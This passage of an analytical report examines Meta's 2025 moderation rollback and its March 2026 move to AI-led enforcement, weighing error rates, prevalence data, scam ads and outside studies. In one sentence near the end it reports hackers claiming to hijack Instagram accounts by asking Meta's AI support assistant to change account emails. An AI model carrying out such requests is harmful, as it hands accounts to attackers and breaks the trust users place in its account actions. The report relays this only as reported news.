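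The smaller categories are more informative because they contain the less severe violations that Meta had stopped searching for. Facebook removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier and its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget. The looser rules explain part of that fall. Action on bullying and harassment also fell, from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million, or 35%, but Meta did not rewrite the bullying policy in the same way, so reduced enforcement is a likelier cause there than looser rules.

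Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) gives a separate count of removals that qualify for a notice to the user. This count excludes categories such as high-volume spam and phishing, so its scope is closer to that of Kaplan's estimate. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, these removals fell from over 1.1 billion to over 790 million on Facebook and rose from over 161 million to over 169 million on Instagram. Combined, they fell by about a quarter. The 2025 Facebook figure is more than three times the 230 million in the "everything else" row, so Meta evidently counts removals in more than one way.

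The 90% claim can still be roughly checked. Excluding fake accounts, Meta removed about 1 billion items in the last quarter of 2024. The precision and false-positive figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply around 490 million removals, about half as many. If 10% to 20% of the earlier removals were wrong, Meta made 100 to 200 million mistakes in that quarter, compared with 53 million in the later one. Mistakes would then have fallen by 47% to 74% worldwide.

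This calculation applies Kaplan's estimate to spam, which the estimate was never meant to cover. It also ignores that Meta's later precision measure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions, which would exaggerate the fall in mistakes. Given these limits, the result tentatively supports a large reduction in mistakes, though one well short of 90%, with at least half of it coming from removing less content.

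### Removing less on purpose

Meta said openly that it intended to remove less. In his January 2025 video, Zuckerberg described the change as a trade-off in which Meta would catch less harmful material but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. EMARKETER quotes Kaplan's complaint that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too much content being censored that shouldn't have been". Meta attributed a fall in removals in early 2025 partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. It also reported that people appealed less often and that it restored fewer posts.

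Fewer appeals could mean that Meta was making fewer mistakes or just that it was removing less content. The share of removals that Meta later reversed would be a better test.

Critics objected to Meta presenting the result as an improvement in accuracy. SMEX called the 50% reduction "a byproduct of reduced proactive enforcement". Social Media Today, a trade publication, argued that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes, and cited a fall of about 20% in Meta's proactive detection of bullying. In August, it had made a similar argument about the 75% figure.

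The critics are right about the arithmetic, and their point applies most strongly to the largest claims. But a person whose harmless post stays up has benefited, whether Meta judged the post better or never looked at it. Meta also did more than cut removals across the board. Random cuts would have left its precision unchanged, and auditing systems to find the worst ones is a sensible way to avoid that. Whether the reduction was worth it depends on how many rule-breaking posts also stayed up and how many people saw them, which counts of mistakes don't measure.

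### Wrongly disabled accounts

Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post, because the owner can lose years of photos and messages, and sometimes a business. In 2025, while Meta was reporting fewer mistakes, users complained that it was disabling accounts for no good reason.

*What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* (2025), a discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, collected some of these complaints at the end of August. One reader wrote that they had been banned that morning and asked whether others had lost personal or business accounts. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company acts on accounts that break its policies and that "people can appeal if they think we've made a mistake". The spokesperson did not say how many bans were wrongful or whether wrongful bans had increased.

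In *Meta AI Wrongly Accuses Teacher Of Child Exploitation*, Fabbri describes a Canadian high-school teacher whose Instagram account Meta suspended over false allegations of child exploitation after its automated moderation flagged it. She lost access to 15 years of photos and to an account she used for work. Meta restored the account only after the broadcaster CBC Toronto asked about it.

Complaints like these cannot show how common the problem was. People write in because they have a grievance, some of them may have broken the rules, and the headline figure of "tens of thousands" is not based on a count from Meta. The complaints do show that the appeals process failed at least some people with a good case. They also concern child exploitation, one of the high-severity areas in which Meta had promised to keep searching proactively, so reducing automated enforcement of minor violations would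 not help someone in the teacher's position.

Meta's published measures may miss wrongly disabled accounts almost entirely. Meta calculates precision from samples of content it acted on, and its false-positive count covers "non-violating content items". A disabled account is not a piece of content, although it may contain thousands of posts. Meta might count a single mistake if one wrongly flagged photo leads to a ban, and none if the ban results from suspicious behaviour rather than a particular post.

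Even a tiny error rate in removing accounts could affect many people. Meta acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025. If one in 10,000 had belonged to a real person, about 69,000 people would have lost their accounts. That rate is hypothetical, since Meta does not report how often it mistakes a real account for a fake one.

Meta can also leave accounts up for too long. It gives an account a "strike" for breaking a rule, and restricts or disables accounts that accumulate strikes. Nightingale quotes court testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety, that an account could have 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Instagram suspended it at the seventeenth. Post-level precision would not reflect this leniency either, because all 16 removals could have been correct.

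Meta made some account penalties milder in 2025. People with a first, non-severe strike could have it removed by completing a short course on the rule they had broken, which cleared more than two million strikes. Nearly half of those who answered a survey question said they hadn't known the rule. Participants had generally broken a rule, so the programme reduced penalties but did not correct wrongful bans.

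In December Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it was not enforcing "policies that no longer exist". It didn't report how many accounts it had restored. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced that the Board would examine for the first time Meta's approach to disabling accounts. The Board had by then been issuing recommendations on posts for about five years. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that complaints continued into 2026.

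## Did more harmful content stay on the platforms?

People on Facebook saw more violent and graphic content in 2025 than at the end of 2024, and Meta attributed part of the increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying increased slightly. The official figure for hateful conduct did not increase, but Meta had narrowed its rule against such conduct, so the figure can't show whether people saw more abuse. The evidence on high-severity violations, which Meta had promised to keep searching for, is mixed. Meta sent more reports of child exploitation to the US clearinghouse, but internal documents suggest that it knowingly left many fraudulent ads running.

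### A year of prevalence figures

Seven weeks after the January announcement, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) said the company had so far seen no "meaningful impact on prevalence", although it had stopped proactively removing some content. The table shows what Meta reported for that quarter and the next four, with its explanation for each change. Meta's overviews did not give a figure for every change.

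| Quarter | Bullying and harassment | Violent and graphic content | Adult nudity and sexual activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Facebook 0.06–0.07% | Facebook 0.06–0.07%. Up on Instagram: adjustments to detection | Down on both platforms: adjustments to detection |
| Q1 2025 | Facebook 0.07–0.08%: a spike in sharing in March | Facebook about 0.09%: more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes | No exception reported |
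| Q2 2025 | No exception reported | Up on Facebook: changes made to reduce mistakes | Apparent rise on Instagram: better measurement |
| Q3 2025 | Up on Facebook: "largely" reviewer training and labelling | Up on both platforms, to 0.19–0.20% on Facebook: "largely" reviewer training and labelling | Up on both platforms, to 0.06–0.07% on Instagram: "largely" reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | No exception reported | Facebook 0.15–0.16%, down: adjustments to detection. Instagram 0.09–0.10% | Instagram 0.09–0.11%, apparent rise: reviewer training and labelling. Facebook 0.10–0.11% |

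Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views at the end of 2024 to 15 or 16 a year later, after a peak of 19 or 20. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would, on average, have seen one such post about every eight days at the start of that period and about every three days at the end. All four reports for 2025 described prevalence as consistent in most areas. That was fair for the comparisons they made, since each covered only the change from the previous quarter and listed violent content as an exception.

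In this category, Meta removes content that glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, but it allows some graphic posts that raise awareness of current events, sometimes behind a warning. Labellers therefore have to judge why someone posted a video as well as what it shows, which makes this category sensitive to changes in their training.

The evidence on bullying is more favourable to Meta. Its estimated prevalence on Facebook rose by about one view in 10,000 in the first quarter, while Facebook's removals for bullying were 35% lower than a year earlier. Prevalence should have risen more if most of the posts that stayed up as a result had broken the rules and been widely seen, so many of them may have been harmless or had few viewers. However, the prevalence estimate leaves out bullying that people can recognise only from context.

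A Meta spokesman told the news agency AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But Meta's looser rules excluded some posts from that count, such as those calling gay people mentally ill, so people could have seen more of what the old rules banned even if the measured prevalence did not rise.

### How much of the rise did Meta cause?

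Meta said its work to reduce enforcement mistakes contributed to the increases in violent content in the first half of 2025. It attributed the first-quarter rise, from about 0.065% to 0.09%, both to this work and to people sharing more violating content. For the second-quarter rise, it gave this work as the only cause. Meta said it had since taken steps to limit the increase, including better guidance for enforcement.

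In the third quarter, Meta changed its explanation, saying that the latest rises in all three categories came "largely" from better reviewer training and workflows, which affect how people label the samples. Between the first and third quarters, violent content on Facebook rose by a further 0.10 to 0.11 percentage points, roughly four times the first-quarter increase. Part of that rise came in the second quarter, when Meta attributed it to its own changes, and the rest came in the third. The second-quarter overview gave no figure, so it does not show how much came in each quarter.

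A figure for the second quarter would only partly solve the problem. The word "largely" allows for some real rise in the third quarter as well, and Meta did not estimate its size. For the first quarter, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of people sharing more harmful posts from the effect of Meta removing fewer. The two causes also interact, because a surge in violent videos raises prevalence more when a company removes fewer of them.

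Meta could largely settle the labelling question by having its newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from late 2024, but its quarterly overviews contain no such comparison. If reviewers now recognise violations they used to overlook, people were already seeing those violations, and the 2024 figures were too low.

Prevalence fell by about a fifth in one quarter at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the fall to adjustments to its proactive detection technology. It had given the same explanation for a fall in nudity a year earlier. By Meta's own account, then, the settings of its detection systems noticeably affect what people see, which makes them hard to dismiss as a possible cause when prevalence rises.

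### Fewer searches for bullying and hate

Meta acknowledged in May 2025 that, of the content it acted on, its systems were finding a smaller share before users did. But it would continue to proactively hide bullying from teenagers.

Social Media Today cited a 20% fall in proactive detection of bullying, which took place over the three quarters to September 2025, and a marked decline for hateful conduct. It concluded that users were seeing more rule-breaking content. That may be true, but a lower proactive rate doesn't prove it, because the rate falls when users report more posts, even if Meta's systems find as many as before.

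In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Safety Off*, a report based partly on Meta's transparency data. It covered violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, the three areas in which Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) says Meta had scaled back proactive enforcement. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that Meta's automated systems removed a total of 35 million items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. Over the same period, "public reports" rose from 3 million to 3.5 million.

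The second pair of numbers, which Ynet presents as user reports, probably counts items that Meta acted on after a report, since three million reports would be very few for platforms of this size. If so, removals after user reports rose by half a million, which offset about 3% of the 17.8 million drop in proactive removals. The proactive rate would have fallen only from 92% to 83%, even though Meta's systems removed about half as much.

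Some of the lost removals were mistakes. If one in five of the original 35 million removals was wrong, the high end of Kaplan's estimate, eliminating every mistake would account for 7 million fewer removals and leave almost 11 million to explain. The looser hate speech rules explain some of these, and people may have posted less rule-breaking material, although there is no evidence that they did. The rest would be violations that stayed up. This is only a rough check, because error rates for bullying and hate speech could be higher than Kaplan's average, but fewer mistakes alone probably can't explain the drop.

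### Did the focus on high-severity violations show?

If Meta moved its effort from insults to serious crime, enforcement against serious crime should have held steady or improved. Removals don't show this consistently. Social Media Today found that Meta also took less action in the second quarter of 2025 under its rules on dangerous organisations, which cover terrorism and organised hate. Removals may have fallen because there was less such material to find, and a bug had already disrupted enforcement against organised hate earlier in the year. Drug removals on Instagram had fallen even before January 2025 because Meta was correcting excessive enforcement.

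**Child exploitation.** Meta sends reports called CyberTips to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation. Meta's counts of these reports cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

| Quarter | All CyberTips | Inappropriate interactions with children | Shared abuse images and videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | over 2 million | over 150,000 | over 1.8 million |
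| Q1 2025 | over 1.7 million | over 281,000 | over 1.4 million |
| Q2 2025 | over 2 million | over 528,000 | over 1.5 million |
| Q3 2025 | over 2 million | over 486,000 | over 1.6 million |
| Q4 2025 | over 2.6 million | over 660,000 | over 2 million |

The total number of reports grew by about 30% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The increase during 2025, from 1.7 million to 2.6 million, was larger because the total had dipped in the first quarter. Most of the growth came from reports of inappropriate interactions, such as adults soliciting images from children or trying to meet them. These reports more than quadrupled. Reports of images and videos fell by about a fifth in the first quarter and ended the year only slightly above where they had started.

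These numbers fit Meta's promise, particularly for interactions, which systems that match known images cannot detect. But a count of reports can rise because Meta looks harder, because more adults target children, or because the company reports weaker suspicions than before. The count also doesn't show how many reports gave the police enough information to identify anyone. A company could raise its count by reporting every doubtful message, but this would make investigators' work harder.

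The failure is clearer in advertising, where advertisers pay Meta to show their content. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. Most showed an AI-altered photo of a child, and the vast majority promoted Chinese AI apps, many of which could "nudify" people. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for nudify apps and sent legal warnings to 46 companies. The 300 or so ads identified in the report are too few to estimate how often Meta misses such material.

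Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither figure includes the scam ads that Meta never removed.

Internal Meta documents give some idea of how many scam ads there were. Jeff Horwitz reported on them for Reuters in November 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces his investigation. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In December 2024, its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

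The figures of 15 billion a day and 159 million a year aren't comparable, because the first is the number of times users see an ad and the second is the number of separate ads, however many people saw each one. The 15 billion estimate also dates from before January 2025, so it describes the problem Meta started with rather than the result of its new approach.

The documents are more revealing about how Meta decided what to remove:

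- Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged less certain suspects more for their ads, to discourage them.
- A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.
- In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.
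- Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules, although the others violated "the spirit of the policy".

The 95% threshold is an extreme case of the trade-off between mistakes and misses. If the system's predictions are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it rates 90% likely to be fraudsters are fraudsters. Meta let all 100 continue to spare the ten honest ones, and it earned money from the other 90. The Singapore example shows that recall doesn't account for scams that Meta's rules allow. Leaving one up doesn't count as a missed violation, so recall could be perfect while these scams remain on the platform.

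Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents "present a selective view". He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that charging suspect advertisers more had reduced scam reports in tests and slightly reduced revenue. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over the previous 18 months.

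That 58% is Meta's best evidence of improvement, but the period it covers began well before January 2025, and the measure depends on users choosing to report. They had little reason to, since Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them.

According to a second Reuters story, from December 2025, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. The team then had to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to an internal document, and Meta later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

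Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. Meta had shown that it could halve the problem in six months, but most of the improvement disappeared while the company was describing fraud as a priority.

### What outside studies found

*More Transparency and Less Spin*, an early 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), gave the first widely quoted estimate, predicting that enforcement "could be halted in 97% of key areas", including hate speech, bullying, and violence or incitement. NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* reports the related estimate of 277 million additional harmful posts a year. These predictions are upper limits at best, because they concern enforcement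 that Meta might give up, and Meta kept some of it. CCDH's later figures show a serious but partial reduction, with proactive removals falling by about half in three of the main areas.

CCDH's 2026 report also examined abuse of politicians, using nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The comments came from the six months before the change and the six months after. Researchers classified them with two language models and checked the results by hand. Violent threats rose much less as a share of all comments than in the widely reported finding that they had quadrupled, because the total number of comments in the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

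| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Threats and hateful comments each became about 70% more common as a share of all comments, but bullying did not become more common. The share is a better guide than the raw number to whether weaker enforcement was responsible, because more comments would bring more threats even if Meta removed the same proportion as before. The raw number still matters to a politician who receives four times as many death threats.

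Meta was still responsible for part of the growth in comments. Ynet notes that the company had also stopped limiting political content in people's feeds and begun recommending it more. The political situation also changed between the two periods. The first six months included a presidential election, and a new president was in office for most of the second six. The models were about 79% accurate, so individual counts are uncertain, but the ratios would still hold if the error rate was similar in both periods.

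Meta's spokesman said the company could not address the claims because it had not received the report before publication. According to Ynet, WIRED found that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance, and many of the comments cited in the report reportedly disappeared shortly before it was published. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules and had missed these violations for roughly a year. The study's results are compatible with a stable prevalence of harmful content worldwide, because comments under 100 politicians' posts are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook.

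An earlier study has a similar problem because the total number of comments grew. *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) examined 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and conducted the study, counted an average of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day until 4 February and almost 30 a day afterwards. But comments of all kinds increased eightfold. ADL described the antisemitic proportion as relatively consistent, and its rounded figures would imply that it fell. The jump also came four weeks after Meta's announcement, so the new rules already applied for most of the "before" period. These politicians did receive more antisemitic comments, but the study provides little evidence about the cause.

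*How Meta's new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* covers a longer period before the change. It measures the average toxicity of 230,094 Facebook posts containing neutral words such as "woman" and "girls", in all EU languages, from November 2024 to March 2025. Toxicity settled 30–40% above its November level after the change, but it had started rising in mid-December and peaked over the holidays. The article suggests that users may have anticipated looser moderation after Meta complained publicly about its error rates. That seems unlikely, as few people would change how they post because of an executive's remarks. Because the rise began in December, the January changes probably didn't start it, though they might have helped keep toxicity high.

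None of these three studies compares Facebook with a platform that kept its rules and enforcement the same. Such a comparison would help separate the effect of Meta's decisions from the effect of an unusually heated few months in politics.

The campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed users of Meta's platforms. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports that 72% of 7,032 respondents thought harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, while 23% had noticed no change. Two-thirds said they had witnessed such content, and about a quarter said they had been targets of it. Meta declined to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*.

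The groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media, partly because they feared that trolls would distort a more open survey. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "not generalizable to all Meta users". People who follow a campaign against Meta's changes are more likely to have noticed harm and to blame the changes for it. One question opened with the words "Following Meta's recent rollbacks". There was no 2024 survey to compare the answers with. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents who had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms, with one in six in its summary and 23% in a chart.

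Respondents' descriptions of their experiences are more useful than the percentages, especially for showing how Meta handled reports. One person said that in a single night they reported at least ten comments that incited violence against LGBT people, and that Meta replied in under a minute that it had found nothing wrong. Another said they had repeatedly reported a meme that appeared to celebrate the suicide of transgender people, and that Meta replied each time that the meme did not break the rules.

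## What did Meta announce in March 2026, and what do its test results show?

Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would move to AI-led enforcement "over the next few years". The early test results it published are encouraging for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but only one covers both enforcement mistakes and missed violations. None concerns hate speech, bullying or political speech.

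### The plan

Meta had hinted at the change in its December 2025 integrity report. It said that in one test, large language models had detected celebrity impersonation better than both its automated systems and its human reviewers, and that it expected to need less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

Meta made the March announcement in a newsroom post and a companion policy page. In the post, it cited the "positive results" of its 2025 changes and said it had been experimenting with new AI systems "to build on this progress". But much of that progress probably came from removing less content, so it is weak evidence about systems meant to catch more violating content.

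Meta said it would deploy the systems once it had seen them "consistently perform better" than its current methods. On the policy page, Meta set a stricter condition, requiring better performance "in all of our tests" before it moved to "AI-first enforcement". Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes the first condition as if Meta had already met it. Meta may have thought it had met the condition in some areas, because it wrote in its integrity report of the same day that it was beginning to deploy the systems.

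As AI takes on more work, Meta plans to rely less on vendors and strengthen its own systems and workforce. It did not name the vendors or say how many of their reviewers would lose work. Bloomberg puts the number of contractors in the thousands, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta could save a lot of money. According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters had reported a week earlier that Meta planned to lay off 20% or more of its own staff, partly to offset the cost of AI. A spokesperson for Meta Ireland called the Reuters report "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches".

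Meta gave two examples of work that suits AI: repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People will still write the rules, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. In the newsroom post, Meta said people would "play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement. On the policy page, Meta promised more firmly that people will make the final decision on those appeals.

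That promise could help someone like the Canadian teacher whose account Meta wrongly suspended over alleged child exploitation, but only after she had lost the account and appealed. Meta did not promise that a person would make the original decision to disable an account or hear an appeal over a single post. Users can still report posts and appeal removals, but software might handle both without human review.

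Meta also said that its Community Standards "aren't changing as a part of this shift". But in the integrity report it published that day, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a far-left movement, when the content also contained signs of a threat. Comparisons of enforcement before and after March 2026 need to account for rule changes like this one.

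Alongside the enforcement plan, Meta launched an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. It had begun testing the assistant on Facebook in December, according to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The assistant typically answers questions in under five seconds. On Facebook, it can also handle some requests, such as reporting a scam, resetting a password or changing a privacy setting, and show users why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. Meta planned to bring these functions to Instagram later. In the US and Canada, the assistant also began helping some people who were locked out of their accounts. Meta said that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but it did not say how many.

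### The test results

Meta published five main results. It gave no dates, sample sizes or margins of error for any of them.

| Result | Compared with | Covers misses? | Covers mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much sexual solicitation caught, with a rate of mistakes over 60% lower | Meta's review teams | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 additional scam attempts stopped per day | What review teams had caught | Yes, but without a total | No |
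| 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Not stated | Indirectly | No |
| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Not stated | Indirectly | No |
| Coverage of languages spoken by 98% of people online | About 80 languages | No | No |

The solicitation test is the most informative because Meta reported both fewer misses and fewer mistakes, and moving a threshold alone could not have reduced both. If the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts, the AI judged them better. The reviewers would also have missed at least half of the violations, since the AI caught twice as many as they did and can't have caught more than all of them.

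However, Meta did not say whether the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts. If the AI scanned everything while the reviewers checked flagged and reported posts, it could have caught twice as much just by looking at more posts. Users would still benefit, but the test would be evidence of greater capacity rather than better judgement.

Meta also did not define the "rate of mistakes" or give its starting level. A 60% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 20%, or from 5% to 2%. Wrongful removals could also fall by less than 60% if the AI removes more posts overall. Suppose reviewers removed 90 rule-breaking posts and 10 harmless ones, an error rate of 10%. An AI that removes 180 rule-breaking posts with an error rate of 4% also removes seven or eight harmless ones. The error rate falls by 60%, but wrongful removals fall by only about a quarter.

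Meta compared the new systems with human reviewers, so the result doesn't show that they are better than the classifiers it already had. A week after the announcement, Ben Whitelaw said in *For Meta or Worse*, an episode of his podcast with Masnick about online speech, that AI could probably have caught twice as much solicitation as human reviewers even before the recent boom. Results for one narrow rule are also a poor guide to the rest. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta's later averages were much more modest, at 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more violations found.

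### Scams

In the 5,000 scam attempts a day, scammers tried to trick people into giving away their login details. Meta said "no existing review team" had caught these attempts before. This is evidence of fewer misses, but nobody can calculate the share the AI caught without knowing the total number of such attempts. Meta also did not say whether its existing software could have caught them.

Five thousand attempts a day is small compared with the number of scam ads and accounts Meta removes. It removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day. It also removed 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres that year, or about 30,000 a day, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because an ad or an account is not the same as an attempt to steal a password.

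In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting almost 14,000 valid reports a day about fraudsters messaging users. That figure may be a closer comparison, and it is nearly three times the number of attempts in the new test. So the AI was a useful addition to Meta's defences, but plenty of scams probably still got through.

Meta did not say how many harmless messages, links or accounts the system blocked. The system could have blocked 50 harmless items or 50,000 while stopping 5,000 scams a day, and the published result would be the same.

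Meta's AI detected a fake website posing as a popular sporting goods store from its combination of the store's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta then tested the AI more broadly, and people saw 7% fewer ads containing scams or other serious violations.

This 7% fall in views is the smallest percentage Meta published, but it may be the most useful because it measures what people saw. A large number of removals can be misleading if hardly anyone saw the ads or if scammers quickly replaced them, and a fall in views accounts for both. There were still 93 views of such ads for every 100 before.

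A 7% cut in the 15 billion scam ads a day that Meta estimated internally in 2024 would prevent about 1 billion views a day. But Meta did not say that the test covered all of its platforms, and the older estimate used a different definition.

Meta did not say how long the test lasted, where it ran or whether there was a comparison group that the AI did not protect. If there was none, some of the fall in scam ads could be due to other measures or to a quiet period for scammers. Meta is also verifying the identity of more advertisers, which will make it hard to credit later falls to AI alone. It aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. Meta said that its technology for detecting fake websites worked "with higher precision", but it gave no figure and did not report how many honest advertisers the system had blocked.

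In Meta's other anecdote, the AI detected an account takeover from a login at a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. Each change looked harmless to a human reviewer, but together they suggested that the account had been stolen. This example shows that the system can make such connections, but not how often it does, or how often it locks out someone who has just moved abroad and updated their profile. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* that by June, hackers were claiming to have taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's new support assistant to change the email address.

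### Impersonated celebrities

The fall of over 80% in user reports of impersonators is one of the hardest results to interpret, because Meta counted reports rather than fake accounts. Reports can fall because there are fewer impersonators, because the remaining ones are more convincing, or because users have given up on reporting them.

Meta also described the result in two ways. In the newsroom post, it said that catching more impersonators "helped" to reduce reports about "the most impersonated celebrities". On the policy page, it credited AI with an 80% fall in reports of "high-profile impersonation", which sounds like a broader group. The newsroom wording is more cautious, but if Meta picked the celebrities with the most reports before the test, some of them were probably getting unusually many at the time, and their numbers would have tended to fall anyway.

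Other defences may also have contributed. Meta had already enrolled nearly 500,000 public figures in a facial recognition programme that detects scam ads misusing their faces, according to its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). The 58% fall in user reports of scam ads, which Meta cited to Horwitz and Tham of Reuters, also came before Meta announced the new systems.

The 58% fall shows why the starting date matters, even though scam ads and fake accounts are different problems. Suppose reports about a celebrity fell from 100 to 42 because of older measures, and then to 20 after Meta introduced the new AI. The total fall would be 80%, but the AI would account for only 22 of the 80 fewer reports. An 80% fall measured from the AI's introduction would be much more impressive.

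The AI could mistake fan pages, parodies and people who share a famous name for impersonators. Meta said its AI looks for fake fan sentiment and misleading profile descriptions, so it has to distinguish real fans from pretend ones. Meta didn't report how many genuine fan accounts it had removed.

### Languages

Meta said that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, "far beyond" its previous coverage of around 80 languages. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages, so together they don't show how many people gained coverage. Some languages have far more speakers than others, and 80 widely spoken ones could already have covered most people online.

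Covering a language also does not guarantee accuracy in it. Meta already covered Slovenian and Maltese in early 2025, yet it reversed automated actions on ordinary Facebook posts about four times as often in Maltese as in Slovenian. Meta said the systems could do everything in its list of examples in all of these languages, but it did not break down any of the new test results by language.

Whitelaw called the language claim one of the announcement's "big flashing warning lights" and doubted that the systems would have the cultural context they needed. To test the claim, he asked Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp which languages and subcultures the new AI would cover. The chatbot described a product from a company unrelated to Meta. Mike Masnick, his co-host, replied that chatbots are bad at describing themselves but much better at a limited task such as comparing a post with a policy. Masnick's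 point seems right, and the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how well Meta moderates posts. But Whitelaw's doubt about cultural context remains, because a system can interpret every word of a post correctly and still miss its local meaning.

### Subjects missing from the tests

All of Meta's examples concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts or sexual solicitation. Many of these cases involve finding out a fact, such as whether an account belongs to a singer or whether a shop owns its web address. Hate speech is often harder to judge because a decision can depend on a fine distinction in the rules, such as the one between "killers" and "kill". Nothing Meta published in March shows whether the new systems can apply such distinctions more reliably than people do.

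The gap matters because wrongful removals of political and social speech were among the main complaints that the 2025 changes were meant to address. Meta also reported no results for terrorism, child exploitation or drugs, three of the areas in which it had promised to keep searching for violations. It reported none for graphic content either, even though it had singled out reviews of such content as suitable work for AI. These reviews can be repetitive, but they also require judging why someone posted a video.

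Meta reasonably started with scams, which cost people money and which few users would defend as free expression. But the company said AI enforcement would expand "across more policy areas", and success against fake shops is weak evidence of how the systems will handle arguments over immigration.

Meta claimed that the systems understand niche subcultures, slang, emoji and regional code words. On the policy page, its example of early success at "finding these nuances" was the fake sporting goods store, which it had caught without having to understand any slang. A few days later, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They also saw potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation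 in less widely used languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. The published tests don't show whether Meta's systems have overcome the weaknesses the co-chairs described.

### How Meta tests the systems

Meta described its testing process on the policy page:

1. Before a system makes real enforcement decisions, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.
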